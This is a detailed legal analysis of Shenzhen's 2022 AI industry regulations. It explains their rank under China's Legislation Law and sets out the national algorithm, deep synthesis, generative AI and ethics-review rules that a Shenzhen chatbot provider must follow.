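# Shenzhen's 2022 AI regulations and China's national AI rules

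## Placing the Shenzhen law in China's legal order

Shenzhen is a city in the southern province of Guangdong and China's oldest special economic zone, an area where the central government allows economic and legal arrangements different from those in the rest of the country. On 30 August 2022 the Standing Committee of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress, the permanent body of the city's legislature, passed the Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen Special Economic Zone (the Shenzhen law). They took effect on 1 November 2022 and were the first Chinese law devoted to the AI industry. Shenzhen then had more than 1,300 AI companies, the second most in the country, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Sets of regulations take effect* (2022).

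A company that runs an AI service in Shenzhen has to consider both the city's AI law and national rules on algorithms, synthetic content and generative AI. When two of these rules differ, which one prevails depends on who issued each and under what power. Shenzhen's legislature has two lawmaking powers, and the laws it makes under them carry different legal weight.

### What the law contains

The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) have seven chapters and 73 articles. Fifty articles promote the industry: 13 cover research, 11 cover infrastructure such as public data and computing power, 10 cover putting AI to use, and 16 cover money, land and talent. Another 12 are general provisions, 10 concern governance, and the last sets the date the regulations took effect.

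Most of the promotional articles instruct city departments or "encourage" companies and universities. Under Article 21, the city may approve several teams with rival technical approaches and then fund them according to their results. Article 31 requires the city government to build a platform for opening up public data. Article 38 directs municipal agencies and public enterprises to be early users of AI, and Article 54 extends the city's talent benefits, including help with housing and schooling, to people recruited by AI companies. These chapters offer companies many benefits to apply for but impose few obligations on them, with the exception of Article 33, which covers personal data passed to others. The governance chapter provides for an ethics committee and graded supervision, and it lists banned conduct without setting fines of its own.

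Article 2 defines AI as "the simulation, extension, or expansion of human intelligence" by computers, or equipment they control, that sense the environment, acquire knowledge and draw inferences. This definition is very broad, with no threshold of capability or risk, and covers both factory inspection cameras and chatbots. The legislature explained that Chinese law had no definition of AI at the time, so it drew on the State Council's 2017 AI development plan and other policy documents. The city's industry and information technology bureau, 深圳市工业和信息化局 (2026), uses the definition word for word in its procedure for AI subsidies.

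That bureau is also the lead department for the AI industry under Article 6, responsible for implementing, coordinating and supervising the industry's development. The body with the widest role under the Shenzhen law therefore mainly deals with industrial growth. Other departments keep their own responsibilities, including the city's internet regulator, the cyberspace administration.

South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China’s artificial intelligence hub* reported that the drafters deleted a proposed fast-track review for testing medical AI products. The newspaper described what remained as simple encouragement for hospitals to use AI. This slightly understates Article 46, which also encourages hospitals to recognise each other's ethics reviews of clinical trials and allows the use of inspection reports from third-party agencies that national regulators have recognised.

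Shenzhen appears not to have amended the law by December 2026, though the evidence is indirect. On 14 April 2024, a legal database's copy of the Chinese text, 深圳市人民代表大会常务委员会's *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), listed it as in force and unamended. But the city does revise its technology laws. In May 2026 its legislature passed amendments to its law on connected vehicles, which were published in the city government's gazette (深圳市人民政府, 2026). The legislature's own announcements could confirm whether it has also amended the AI law.

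### Why Shenzhen legislated

The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress published an official explanation with the law. In it, the Congress cited the usual ambition to become a world centre of the AI industry, along with two reasons that bear more directly on the law's legal standing.

In October 2020 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a reform plan for Shenzhen covering 2020 to 2025. The plan told the city to take the lead in exploring emerging fields, including AI, self-driving vehicles and big data. According to Xinhua's *China unveils plan to pilot reforms in Shenzhen* (2020), the city was to produce results that could be "replicated and promoted" by 2022, and to produce a model for institution-building across the country by 2025.

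An annex, 中共中央办公厅、国务院办公厅's *深圳建设中国特色社会主义先行示范区综合改革试点首批授权事项清单*, lists 40 matters on which Shenzhen received room to act. Item 21 supports "full" use of the city's zone lawmaking power, widens its scope, and names AI first among the fields where Shenzhen may go ahead of the country. The plan gave Shenzhen political backing, and a fairly pointed request, to use a lawmaking power it had held for decades, but it was probably not the legal basis of the Shenzhen law. The general offices do not pass legislation, and the annex reflects this limit, since item 3, on idle industrial land, depends on a separate authorisation from the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body that passes most national laws.

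Shenzhen also legislated because no national law on the AI industry existed in 2022, and its legislature wanted to be the first to explore Chinese solutions to AI governance. National lawmakers have since filled a little of that gap. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) reported that the NPC Standing Committee added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. The article, quoted in full in 金 (2026), *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*, commits the state to support research, training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It commits only the state, so on its own it does not require companies to file or assess anything.

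China was still not close to passing a comprehensive AI law. NPC Standing Committee chairman Zhao Leji promised only more research on AI legislation for 2026, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026).

### How to rank a Chinese rule

The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the order of precedence and governs who may make which kind of rule. The Congress amended it in March 2023, after the Shenzhen law took effect, and the article numbers below are the current ones. A rule's issuer and form of publication are better guides to its rank than the word "regulations" in an English title, because the State Council and city legislatures both use that word.

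1. If the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passed the text and the President promulgated it, it is a national law. Only the Constitution ranks higher (Articles 98 and 99). The Cybersecurity Law is an example.
2. If the State Council issued it and the premier signed the order, it is an administrative regulation. It ranks below national laws and above local regulations and rules (Article 99).
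3. If a provincial or city people's congress, or its standing committee, published it by announcement, it is a local regulation. Ordinarily it may not contradict national laws or administrative regulations. For a city such as Shenzhen there is a further check, whether the legislature used its special economic zone power.
4. If a ministry or national agency issued it and the head of that body signed the order, it is a departmental rule. Most of the national rules aimed specifically at AI services are of this kind. Such a rule has to implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order, and without a basis in one of these it may not add to anyone's obligations (Article 91). Departmental rules have equal authority among themselves and with the rules that local governments, as distinct from local legislatures, issue (Article 102).
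5. If the text is none of these, it has no place in this ranking. Development plans, technical guidelines and statements of ethical principle usually belong here, such as the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence that a national expert committee issued in 2021. A company may be wise to follow such a document, but it binds only where a binding rule makes it do so.

When one body has issued two inconsistent provisions, the special provision prevails over the general one and the new over the old (Article 103).

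The Legislation Law ranks neither local regulations nor the departmental rules issued by national ministries above the other, and for AI this is the conflict most likely to arise. Under Article 106, when a local regulation and a departmental rule differ on the same matter and it is unclear which applies, the question goes to the State Council. If the State Council favours the local regulation, it can decide that the regulation applies in that locality. If it favours the departmental rule, it must refer the matter to the NPC Standing Committee for a decision.

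This does not make local regulations generally superior to departmental rules. A departmental rule often repeats or carries out a duty from a national law, and a local regulation that contradicted that duty would also conflict with the national law. Checking the rule's legal basis, normally stated in its first article, helps show whether a dispute is only between a city and a ministry or also involves a national law.

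### Shenzhen's two lawmaking powers

Like other large Chinese cities, Shenzhen can pass ordinary local regulations. These may not contradict national laws, administrative regulations or the regulations of Guangdong province, and the province's standing committee has to approve them. Article 81 of the Legislation Law limits their subjects to urban and rural development and management, ecological conservation, historic and cultural preservation, and community-level governance. Under Article 82, a city may legislate within those limits before the state does, but any provision that contradicts a later national law or administrative regulation becomes void.

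An AI industry law fits that list badly. It might still qualify, since NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) notes a wide reading of "management" that includes services for individuals and organisations. But research funding, computing power and algorithm governance would be hard to fit even under that reading.

The zone power comes from a different source, the NPC Standing Committee, which granted it on 1 July 1992, according to China Daily's *40 years on development of rule of law in Shenzhen*. The National People's Congress, 全国人民代表大会 (1994), gave the same power to Xiamen, another zone city, on the usual terms that its legislature must follow the Constitution and the "basic principles" of laws and administrative regulations, and report what it passes for the record. The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress (2001) adopted the same test in its own regulation on lawmaking. That regulation reserved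 zone regulations for carrying out special policies that the state had granted the zone and for trying out new systems first, and it required Guangdong's approval only for ordinary city regulations.

A special economic zone regulation can depart from a national law's provisions but not from its basic principles. If a national law gave applicants 30 days to complete a procedure, an ordinary city regulation allowing 60 days would contradict the law and be invalid. A special economic zone regulation could allow 60 days as long as the 30-day limit was not a basic principle of the law, and under Article 101 the longer deadline would prevail inside the zone.

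Shenzhen's power to make zone regulations has limits. Under the Legislation Law, these regulations apply only within the zone (Article 84). The law does not define a "basic principle", so how far they may depart from higher law is open to argument. Article 11 also reserves certain matters for national law, including crimes and punishments, the litigation system and the basic civil system. It is unclear how strictly this list binds Shenzhen, because the 2020 annex encouraged the city to make rules on personal bankruptcy, which come close to at least two of the reserved matters. When Shenzhen reports an enacted zone regulation for the record, it must explain any departures from higher law (Article 109). The body that granted the power may annul a regulation that exceeds it or, if necessary, withdraw the power (Article 108).

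If a zone regulation and a national law are inconsistent and nobody can determine which applies, the NPC Standing Committee decides (Article 106). The position is less clear for departmental rules, because Article 101 allows zone regulations to depart from laws, administrative regulations and local regulations but does not mention departmental rules. The better reading seems to be that a legislature with power to depart from a national law must also have power to depart from a ministry's rule implementing it. However, the text is not conclusive, and a cautious company would expect the State Council procedure to apply.

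The Shenzhen law is a zone regulation, and the clearest sign is in Article 1 of the Chinese text, which says the legislature, 深圳市人民代表大会常务委员会, based the law on the 基本原则, or "basic principles", of relevant laws and administrative regulations. The widely used English translation from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, omits "basic principles" and says only that the legislature acted "in accordance with relevant laws and administrative regulations". An English reader would take that for the ordinary power. The "basic principles" wording also opens a zone regulation on a technology park that the city passed in December 2025, 深圳市人民代表大会常务委员会's *深圳经济特区河套深港科技创新合作区深圳园区条例* (2025). The AI law's title also names the special economic zone, its announcement mentions no approval from Guangdong, and the database copy classes it as a special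 economic zone regulation. Shanghai, which has its own AI law, holds a comparable power only for its Pudong New Area.

Shenzhen can depart from national law, but Article 101 gives priority only to provisions that actually adapt higher law. Neither the Shenzhen law nor its official explanation identifies a national provision that the law replaces. Article 44 allows trials of some low-risk products where no national or local standard exists yet. Elsewhere the drafters deferred to national law, requiring the ethics committee to follow national rules on AI governance and relying on national statutes for penalties. For most purposes, then, a company in Shenzhen cannot cite the city's special status as a reason to disregard a national AI rule.

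## Finding the rules that bind an AI service offered from Shenzhen

Suppose a Shenzhen company launches a chatbot that anyone in mainland China can use. It answers questions, generates images, recommends products and adjusts its offers to each user. Three national departmental rules apply to it: the algorithm recommendation provisions, the deep synthesis provisions and the Interim Measures for generative AI. The Shenzhen law also applies, but most of its requirements for this company are similar to those in the national rules.

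Each national rule requires services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization" to file and complete a security assessment. None defines these phrases, and companies seem to read them broadly. *场景够密，服务够近！备案大模型企业何以扎根广东* (南都大数据研究院, 2026) reports that Guangdong's filed models include one for shipyard engineers, and that over 90% target particular industries. Some of those companies may have filed out of caution, but if a shipyard assistant is on the list, the provider of a general chatbot should assume that it needs to file too.

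### Recommending products and adjusting offers

The CAC issued the algorithm provisions jointly with the ministries for industry and public security and the national market regulator. They took effect on 1 March 2022. Stanford University's DigiChina project translated them as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Article 2 covers internet services that use algorithms to recommend, rank, filter or generate information, so the chatbot's images and its product recommendations both fall under the provisions.

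The company must tell users that it uses such algorithms and publish their purpose, basic principles and main workings (Article 16). Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags the company has attached to them (Article 17). The company also needs a complaints channel and internal systems for checking its algorithms, protecting data and handling security incidents. Article 8 forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, which constrains a chatbot that sells things.

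Adjusting offers is probably the riskiest feature. Article 21 bars the company from using consumers' preferences or buying habits to give them unreasonably different prices or terms. The word "unreasonably" leaves some room, so a discount for every new customer would probably be acceptable. Charging one user 120 yuan and another 100 yuan for the same product because the first rarely compares prices would probably violate the article.

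Article 72(5) of the Shenzhen law bans algorithmic price discrimination and consumer fraud based on users' habits, preferences or ability to pay. It targets conduct that infringes consumers' rights, so it is unlikely to outlaw every personal discount. Article 21 of the national rules does not mention ability to pay, but it covers other "such characteristics", which probably include it. The city's ban therefore changes very little for the chatbot, though it also covers AI that is not an internet service, such as a shop terminal that sets prices.

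Article 71 also requires providers of AI products and services to explain their algorithms in a way the public can easily understand, if the algorithms concern public decisions or commercial fields that touch the public interest. The law does not define those fields. They probably don't include a chatbot that recommends phone cases, but could well include one that recommends loans or medicines. Article 71 would clearly apply if a city department used the chatbot to help decide who receives a benefit. National rules already require the company to publish an account of its algorithms, so the simplest course is to write that account in plain language.

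A company that passes users' shopping histories to merchants should also check the Chinese text of Article 33. In the English translation, the article requires the company to "anonymize" the data. The Chinese term, 去标识化, means de-identification, a weaker step that removes direct identifiers but may leave a person identifiable when the data is combined with other information. National law still treats de-identified data as personal information, so the company's national privacy duties still apply.

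Article 24 requires the company to file within 10 working days of starting the service. The company submits its name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of application, a self-assessment report and the information it plans to publish. If the documents are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to accept the filing and issue a number, which the company must display in its app. The company must file any later changes within 10 working days, and if it closes the service, it has 20 working days to cancel the filing.

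Article 25 gives this task to the national, provincial and "municipal" cyberspace offices. In Chinese legal usage, "municipal" here refers to the four cities with the rank of a province, which include Beijing and Shanghai. Shenzhen is not one of them, though an English reader could easily assume it is covered, so Guangdong's provincial office or the CAC itself decides.

Article 27 separately requires a security assessment under other national regulations and sets no deadline of its own.

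If the company fails to file, inform users or provide the off switch, regulators apply any penalty set by a national law or administrative regulation. If neither sets one, they warn the company and order it to fix the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (Article 31). For unfair pricing or a missed security assessment, Article 32 instead refers regulators to other laws and rules.

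### Generating and labelling content

The rules on synthetic content are in the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in force since 10 January 2023. China Justice Observer, a legal information site, lists the CAC and the ministries for industry and public security as the issuers. Article 23 expressly includes question-and-answer dialogue and image generation in its definition of deep synthesis, so the provisions cover both of the chatbot's main functions.

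The company must verify users' real identities, for example by mobile phone number, before they can publish anything through the service (Article 9). It must review what users enter and what the chatbot produces, keep logs, and report illegal content (Article 10). If a user uploads a photograph of a friend and asks for a different face, the company must prompt the user to tell the friend and obtain the friend's separate consent (Article 14). Tools that generate or edit faces or voices, such as portrait features, also need a security assessment, even if they have no influence on public opinion. The company can do the assessment itself or give it to a professional body (Article 15).

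Article 19 requires filing. The English copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws, does not name the procedure, but the translation on CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, refers to the algorithm provisions, so the deadline of 10 working days applies here too. If the company builds on another firm's model, the other firm is a "technical supporter" and must follow the same filing procedure. New functions that could influence public opinion need a fresh security assessment (Article 20). App stores must check filings and assessments before offering an app (Article 13), so a company that skips them may be unable to reach its users.

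The provisions require two kinds of label. Under Article 16, the company must mark all content its users generate or edit with a technical label that does not interfere with use. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label on content that might mislead the public, including realistic faces and text that imitates a human writer. Article 18 bans anyone from removing or hiding either kind.

In March 2025, the CAC, the two ministries and the national broadcasting regulator issued measures with more detailed rules for labelling AI-generated content. The translated *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025) opens as a notice asking recipients to follow the measures, which suggests that they rank below a departmental rule. Their rank makes little practical difference, because Article 1 bases them on the Cybersecurity Law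 and all three departmental rules, and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, has set the technical details since 1 September 2025. According to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions, the standard covers visible labels, hidden information in a file's metadata, and the placement of watermarks. The chatbot's images therefore need labels of their own, even if its terms of service say that "images may be AI-generated".

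Article 72(6) of the Shenzhen law bans the use of deep synthesis for "prohibited behaviors" but does not define them. To find out what is banned, the company has to look at national law, mainly Article 6 of the deep synthesis provisions. That article forbids fake news, content that other laws prohibit, and activities that endanger national security, harm the country's image or infringe other people's rights. If the chatbot produced a fake news photograph of a flood in Shenzhen, the company would break both rules, but only the national one specifically bans fake news.

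Article 22 of the deep synthesis provisions leaves penalties to existing laws and administrative regulations, with heavier penalties for serious consequences. The provisions contain no scale of fines. If regulators find a large security risk, they can also ask the company to stop updating information or registering new users (Article 21).

### Opening the chatbot to the public

The CAC and six other national bodies issued China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The other six are the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministries for education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply when a company offers generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface (API). They do not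 cover internal use, so the company could test the chatbot on its own staff first.

Article 9 makes the company responsible as the producer of online content, so it cannot treat the chatbot's answers as somebody else's speech. The company must use training data from lawful sources without infringing intellectual property, and it needs consent or another legal ground to use personal information (Article 7). It may not collect personal information it does not need or unlawfully keep chat records that identify users (Article 11). When the company finds illegal output, it must stop the output, correct the model through further training or other measures, and report the matter (Article 14). It must also take steps to keep children from relying too heavily on the service (Article 10).

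The national rule on discrimination covers more grounds than Shenzhen's. Article 72(4) of the Shenzhen law forbids discrimination against users based on race, sex, nationality, ethnicity or religion. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires companies to take effective measures against discrimination on all of these grounds, as well as region, age, profession and health. A company that tests its chatbot only against Shenzhen's list could miss that older users are getting worse offers.

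Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing under the 2022 procedure. The CAC also keeps a separate record of generative AI services, which the algorithm filing may not cover. According to the CAC's latest announcement, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), services file with the national CAC, while apps that directly call an already filed model only register with a local office. Companies can start either procedure through their local office.

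The company files if it trains its own model and registers if it only connects to a filed model through an API. Fine-tuning another firm's model falls between these cases but probably calls for a filing, since 黎 (2026) reported in *稳居全国前列！广东已有164款备案大模型* that Guangdong's filed models include fine-tuned ones.

Neither the Interim Measures nor the announcement gives a deadline for this step. The company should complete it before launch, because a live app must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number.

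By 31 October 2026, the CAC had recorded 1,245 filed services and local offices had registered 955 apps. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registrations have grown faster than filings, as one would expect if more companies are building on existing models.

Guangdong had 230 filed services on 11 November 2026 (第一财经, *广东省新增3款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026), about 18% of the national total on 31 October. By 24 November it had 266, the second most in the country (邹, *广东备案大模型数量达266款，位居全国第二*, 2026). Its share of registered apps is smaller, at about 11%, based on a count of 108 on 20 October (每日经济新闻, *广东省新增7款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026). These counts do not list Shenzhen separately, but at the end of June Guangzhou, the provincial capital, had 94 of Guangdong's 164 filed models, which leaves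 at most 70 for Shenzhen.

### Preparing for the security assessment

The Interim Measures contain no test scores. For numbers, the company can turn to the current security standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025 and available in translation as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Tech Jack Solutions lists four of its thresholds:

- a limit of 5% on contaminated training data
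- 31 categories of safety risk
- a library of at least 10,000 keywords
- a bank of at least 2,000 test questions

If the company checked 1,000 documents from a website and found more than 50 with illegal or harmful content, the sample would exceed the 5% limit.

The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, so it does not bind the company by itself. But the Interim Measures require an assessment without describing it, and the standard is the obvious benchmark to use. Meeting the standard's minimum may not be enough. Guangdong has a local testing system with a question set on the scale of a million items, according to 南方+'s *广东：已备案195款大模型，位居全国前列* (2026). The system is used for companies' own checks, the verification of filings and later inspections, so a chatbot that passes the company's own test of 2,000 questions could still fail on others. The laboratory behind the system also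 runs a help station in Futian, a district of Shenzhen.

A change to the product can bring it under further rules. For example, if the company gave its chatbot the personality of a friend or romantic partner, it would also have to check the interim measures on human-like AI interaction, which took effect on 15 July 2026.

### Penalties and regulators

The Interim Measures, like the deep synthesis provisions, set no fines. Article 21 refers regulators to national laws, starting with the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can warn the company, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, affects the company mainly through its general security duties and penalties, because its new AI article contains only commitments by the state. Guides written before 2026 may list outdated fines.

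Enforcement is active. In July 2026 the CAC reported that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to that month's issue of *人工智能月刊*, a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所). Losing the service for a month would cost most companies far more than the maximum fine of 100,000 yuan in the algorithm provisions.

The Shenzhen law does not fill the gap with fines of its own. Besides discrimination, unfair pricing and prohibited deep synthesis, Article 72 bans four kinds of conduct:

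- products and services that endanger national security or the public interest (72(1))
- violations of privacy or of rights in personal information (72(2))
- products and services that endanger physical or mental health (72(3))
- any other breach of laws, regulations or ethical and security norms (72(7))

Anyone who breaks one of the seven bans faces punishment or liability under the Civil Code and the laws and regulations on national security, personal information and consumer protection. If the chatbot overcharged some users, for instance, consumer law would set the penalty, and the users might also have a civil claim. The penalty clause covers only the seven bans, and the law sets no consequence for breaching Article 71. A company that explained its algorithms badly would therefore face more legal risk under Article 16 of the national algorithm provisions.

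Responsibility is also split among several authorities. In Article 70, the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress encourages people to report violations to the city's industry bureau, which is the lead department, or to industry organisations. The bureau cannot accept national filings. The CAC and its local offices handle filing, labelling and online content, and share supervision with the telecommunications and police authorities. Pricing also concerns the market regulator. A company on good terms with the industry bureau, and perhaps subsidised by it, may still be in breach of every national filing duty.

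### The company's duties and likely mistakes

| Step | What the company must do | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Choose or train a model | Use lawful data and check whether the supplier has filed its model | Assuming that the supplier's filing also covers the company's app |
| Assess security | Assess the service before launch and again when adding functions that could influence public opinion | Treating the recommended standard's minimum numbers as a guaranteed pass |
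| File the algorithm | File within 10 working days of starting the service | Treating compliance with the Shenzhen law as a substitute for national filing |
| File or register the AI service | File its own model with the CAC, or register an app that calls a filed model | Registering a fine-tuned model as if it were a simple API connection |
| Label content | Put visible labels and metadata on generated images | Relying on a notice in the terms of service |
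| Recommend products | Explain the algorithm plainly and let users switch off personalisation | Publishing a technical description that ordinary users cannot follow |
| Adjust offers | Keep price differences reasonable and test for discrimination on all national grounds | Testing only against the shorter list in Article 72(4) |
| Run the service | Verify users, handle complaints, remove illegal content and report changes to the filing within 10 working days | Reporting changes to the city's industry bureau instead of the cyberspace office |

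## Carrying out the ethics and risk review

Filing and labelling apply when a service is about to reach the public. Ethics review starts earlier, while a company is still developing the system, and different ministries oversee it. The national measures set out a full procedure, with committees, deadlines and a list of projects that need a second review. The Shenzhen law adds a risk assessment and graded supervision, but leaves the grading to later measures from the city government.

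### Where the principles come from

The office that carries out China's 2017 AI development plan created a national expert committee on AI governance, according to Sun Yat-sen University's copy of the committee's 2019 principles. On 25 September 2021 this committee published the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) gives their six basic requirements:

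- advance human welfare
- promote fairness and justice
- protect privacy and security
- keep AI controllable and trustworthy
- strengthen accountability
- improve people's grasp of ethics

Another 18 requirements cover managing, developing, supplying and using AI, so the Norms address officials and users as well as companies. Some are fairly concrete. For example, suppliers should tell users that a product contains AI and give them a simple way to leave the AI mode, and people should be able to stop an AI system at any time.

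The Norms do not bind anyone by themselves, because the expert committee that issued them has no lawmaking power. CSET notes that the text contains no penalties or means of enforcement. The Norms leave interpretation to the committee and allow government departments, companies and universities to write more specific rules. Their last article put them into effect on the day of publication, although AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) labels them "proposed" and not yet enacted.

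The 2021 Norms might gain some force in Shenzhen through Article 72, which requires anyone engaged in AI research and application to follow "AI ethical and security norms". The article does not specify which norms, but the 2021 Norms are an obvious candidate. However, the penalties for breaching Article 72 come from other laws, so a company that broke only the Norms would probably not be penalized.

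The city's official explanation cites the Norms as one reason to legislate, but they can't have been the original reason. The city released its draft for public comment on 14 July 2021 (China Justice Observer, *Shenzhen to Issue China's First Local Regulations on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021), more than two months before the Norms appeared.

An older document, the governance principles that the national committee published on 17 June 2019, had more influence on the text. Article 63 lists eight principles for governing the city's AI industry. AI should be in harmony with people, treat them fairly, benefit everyone, respect their privacy, and stay safe and under control. Those involved should share responsibility and collaborate openly, and governance should adapt quickly. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) shows the same eight principles in the same order in the national document, so the city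 almost certainly copied them. In its explanation, the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress called them "internationally recognized", which overstates their standing, since a Chinese committee wrote them.

Shenzhen copied only the headings of the 2019 document into Article 63. In the 2019 document, the paragraph on security calls for AI systems that people can audit, supervise and trace, and the one on fairness calls for removing bias from data collection and algorithm design. Article 63 has none of this detail. It also concerns how the city governs the industry, so it is more guidance for officials than a list of duties for companies.

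### The national review, step by step

In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a policy document on science ethics, which CSET translated as *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). The science ministry and nine other bodies turned this policy into a procedure, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The measures took effect on 1 December 2023 and cover all of science, including animal experiments, gene editing and AI.

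1. **Check whether the project needs a review.** The project team first assesses the ethical risks. A review is necessary for research on people, including research that uses their personal data, and for research on animals. It is also necessary for other work that may create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development (Articles 2 and 9).
2. **Find a committee.** An organisation working in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up an ethics committee if its research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics, a term the measures leave undefined. Other organisations may set one up. A committee needs at least seven members, including experts in the technology, ethics and law, and some members from outside the organisation (Articles 4 and 7). An organisation whose committee is not up to the work must commission another one in writing (Article 13).
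3. **Apply.** The application includes the project plan, its risks, an emergency plan, the source of funding, any conflicts of interest, and a written commitment to research ethics (Article 9).
4. **Wait for the decision.** The committee generally has 30 days after accepting an application. At least five members must attend, and two-thirds of those present must approve the decision, so a meeting of six needs four votes. Two members can handle a project with minimal risk or a small change to an approved plan (Articles 14, 16, 17, 22 and 23).
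5. **Get a second review if the project is on the national list.** A provincial authority or national ministry convenes a panel of outside experts, which generally replies within 30 days. Approval takes two-thirds of the whole panel (Articles 26 to 31).
6. **Keep reporting.** The committee checks an approved project at least once a year, or every six months if it is on the list. The organisation must register its committee and each approved project on the list within 30 days, and submit annual reports by 31 March (Articles 19, 33 and 43 to 45).

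Three of the seven kinds of project on the list involve AI. One is developing systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. Another is developing algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social awareness. The third is developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks.

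Article 47 covers organisations that forge an approval, start without one or go beyond what the committee approved. It sets no fines of its own. The responsible authority applies penalties from other laws and regulations, and the organisation may also face civil or criminal liability. Article 49 makes organisations the first to investigate violations by their own staff, which is a rather weak check on a company that wants its product finished. If the organisation or its head is suspected, a higher authority or the provincial science department investigates instead.

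### What the 2026 measures changed

The AI-specific measures drafted in 2025 took effect on the day they were issued and appear to be the current rule in December 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026), the ministry and other bodies opened a consultation on 7 August 2025 and issued the final version on 20 March 2026. The ministry announced it on 3 April. The Chinese text, 人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）, contains duties and refers to penalties, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) called it a guideline. The 2023 measures still govern whatever the new measures do not cover (Article 35).

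The measures are numbered as a joint ministry document, which suggests that they rank below departmental rules, which are issued by signed order. Companies still have reason to take them seriously, because they are based partly on the national law on scientific progress. Under Article 32, regulators look to that law and the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information for penalties.

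The measures do not seem to require every AI company to have its own ethics committee, although Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) interprets them that way. Article 9 requires companies to set up committees in line with Article 4 of the 2023 measures, which applies only to those doing research in sensitive areas. Article 12 lets organisations without a committee send their projects to an outside service centre. A start-up with eight employees could therefore pay for a review instead of recruiting seven committee members. A centre may not carry out both the first and second reviews of the same project (Article 11).

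The 2026 measures are much more specific about what reviewers should examine. Article 15 has six headings:

- **Human welfare:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- **Fairness:** how the developers chose the training data, and what they have done to prevent discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation".
- **Control:** whether the system copes with extreme situations, and whether users can guide it and intervene.
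- **Transparency:** whether the developers reasonably disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks.
- **Accountability:** whether logs record enough about the data, algorithms and models to trace a problem.
- **Privacy:** whether the project protects private data at every stage, from collection to use.

The committee still has 30 days to decide. It can approve the project, reject it, or require changes and review it again. The Chinese term for the last option, 修改后再审, means that the project must be reviewed again after the changes, although the English translation in Geopolitechs gives it as "approval after modification". A team that made the changes and carried on without a second review would be working without approval. An applicant who disagrees with a decision has only three working days to appeal.

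The same three categories of AI projects still need a second review, as a question-and-answer article in the industry newspaper 中国电子报 confirms, but the exemption is clearer. The 2023 measures waived the second review for projects already subject to "administrative examination and approval" or similar controls, if those controls covered ethics. Article 26 of the new measures expressly includes registration and filing under the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, provided that the regulator's approval or supervision covers compliance with ethical requirements. This exemption could matter to many companies in Shenzhen, where 49 AI models had completed national filing by the end of 2025, according to the mayor's report in the municipal gazette (2026).

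The exemption removes only the second review. Geopolitechs also reports that companies must now submit proof of an ethics review when they file an algorithm, but the measures contain no such requirement.

National authorities are still working out how to run ethics reviews. In May 2026 the industry ministry began trialling ethics review and services in provinces with national pilot zones for AI innovation and application, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Guangdong is probably among them, since the trade site Laoyaoba (2025) reported that Shenzhen's AI action plan aims to build such a zone. The national cybersecurity standards committee also published an ethics and safety guideline on 19 May. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) describes it as a "principle-based reference", so it may help a committee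 prepare its questions but does not require another approval.

### Shenzhen's own procedure

Article 65 of the Shenzhen law requires the city government to establish an AI ethics committee, with the industry bureau handling its daily work. Unlike a company's ethics committee, the city committee drafts ethical norms, studies how algorithms affect employment and personal information, publishes guidelines and examples of good practice, and supervises how companies apply the norms. Article 65 gives it no express power to approve a project, so a company could not use it in place of the national review.

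Article 66 introduces graded supervision based on an application's risk, use and reach. High-risk applications require an assessment and risk warnings in advance. Low- and medium-risk applications require only disclosure in advance and later tracking. The article does not define high risk, name an assessor, specify where companies should disclose their products or set any deadlines. It leaves the grading rules to separate measures from the city government.

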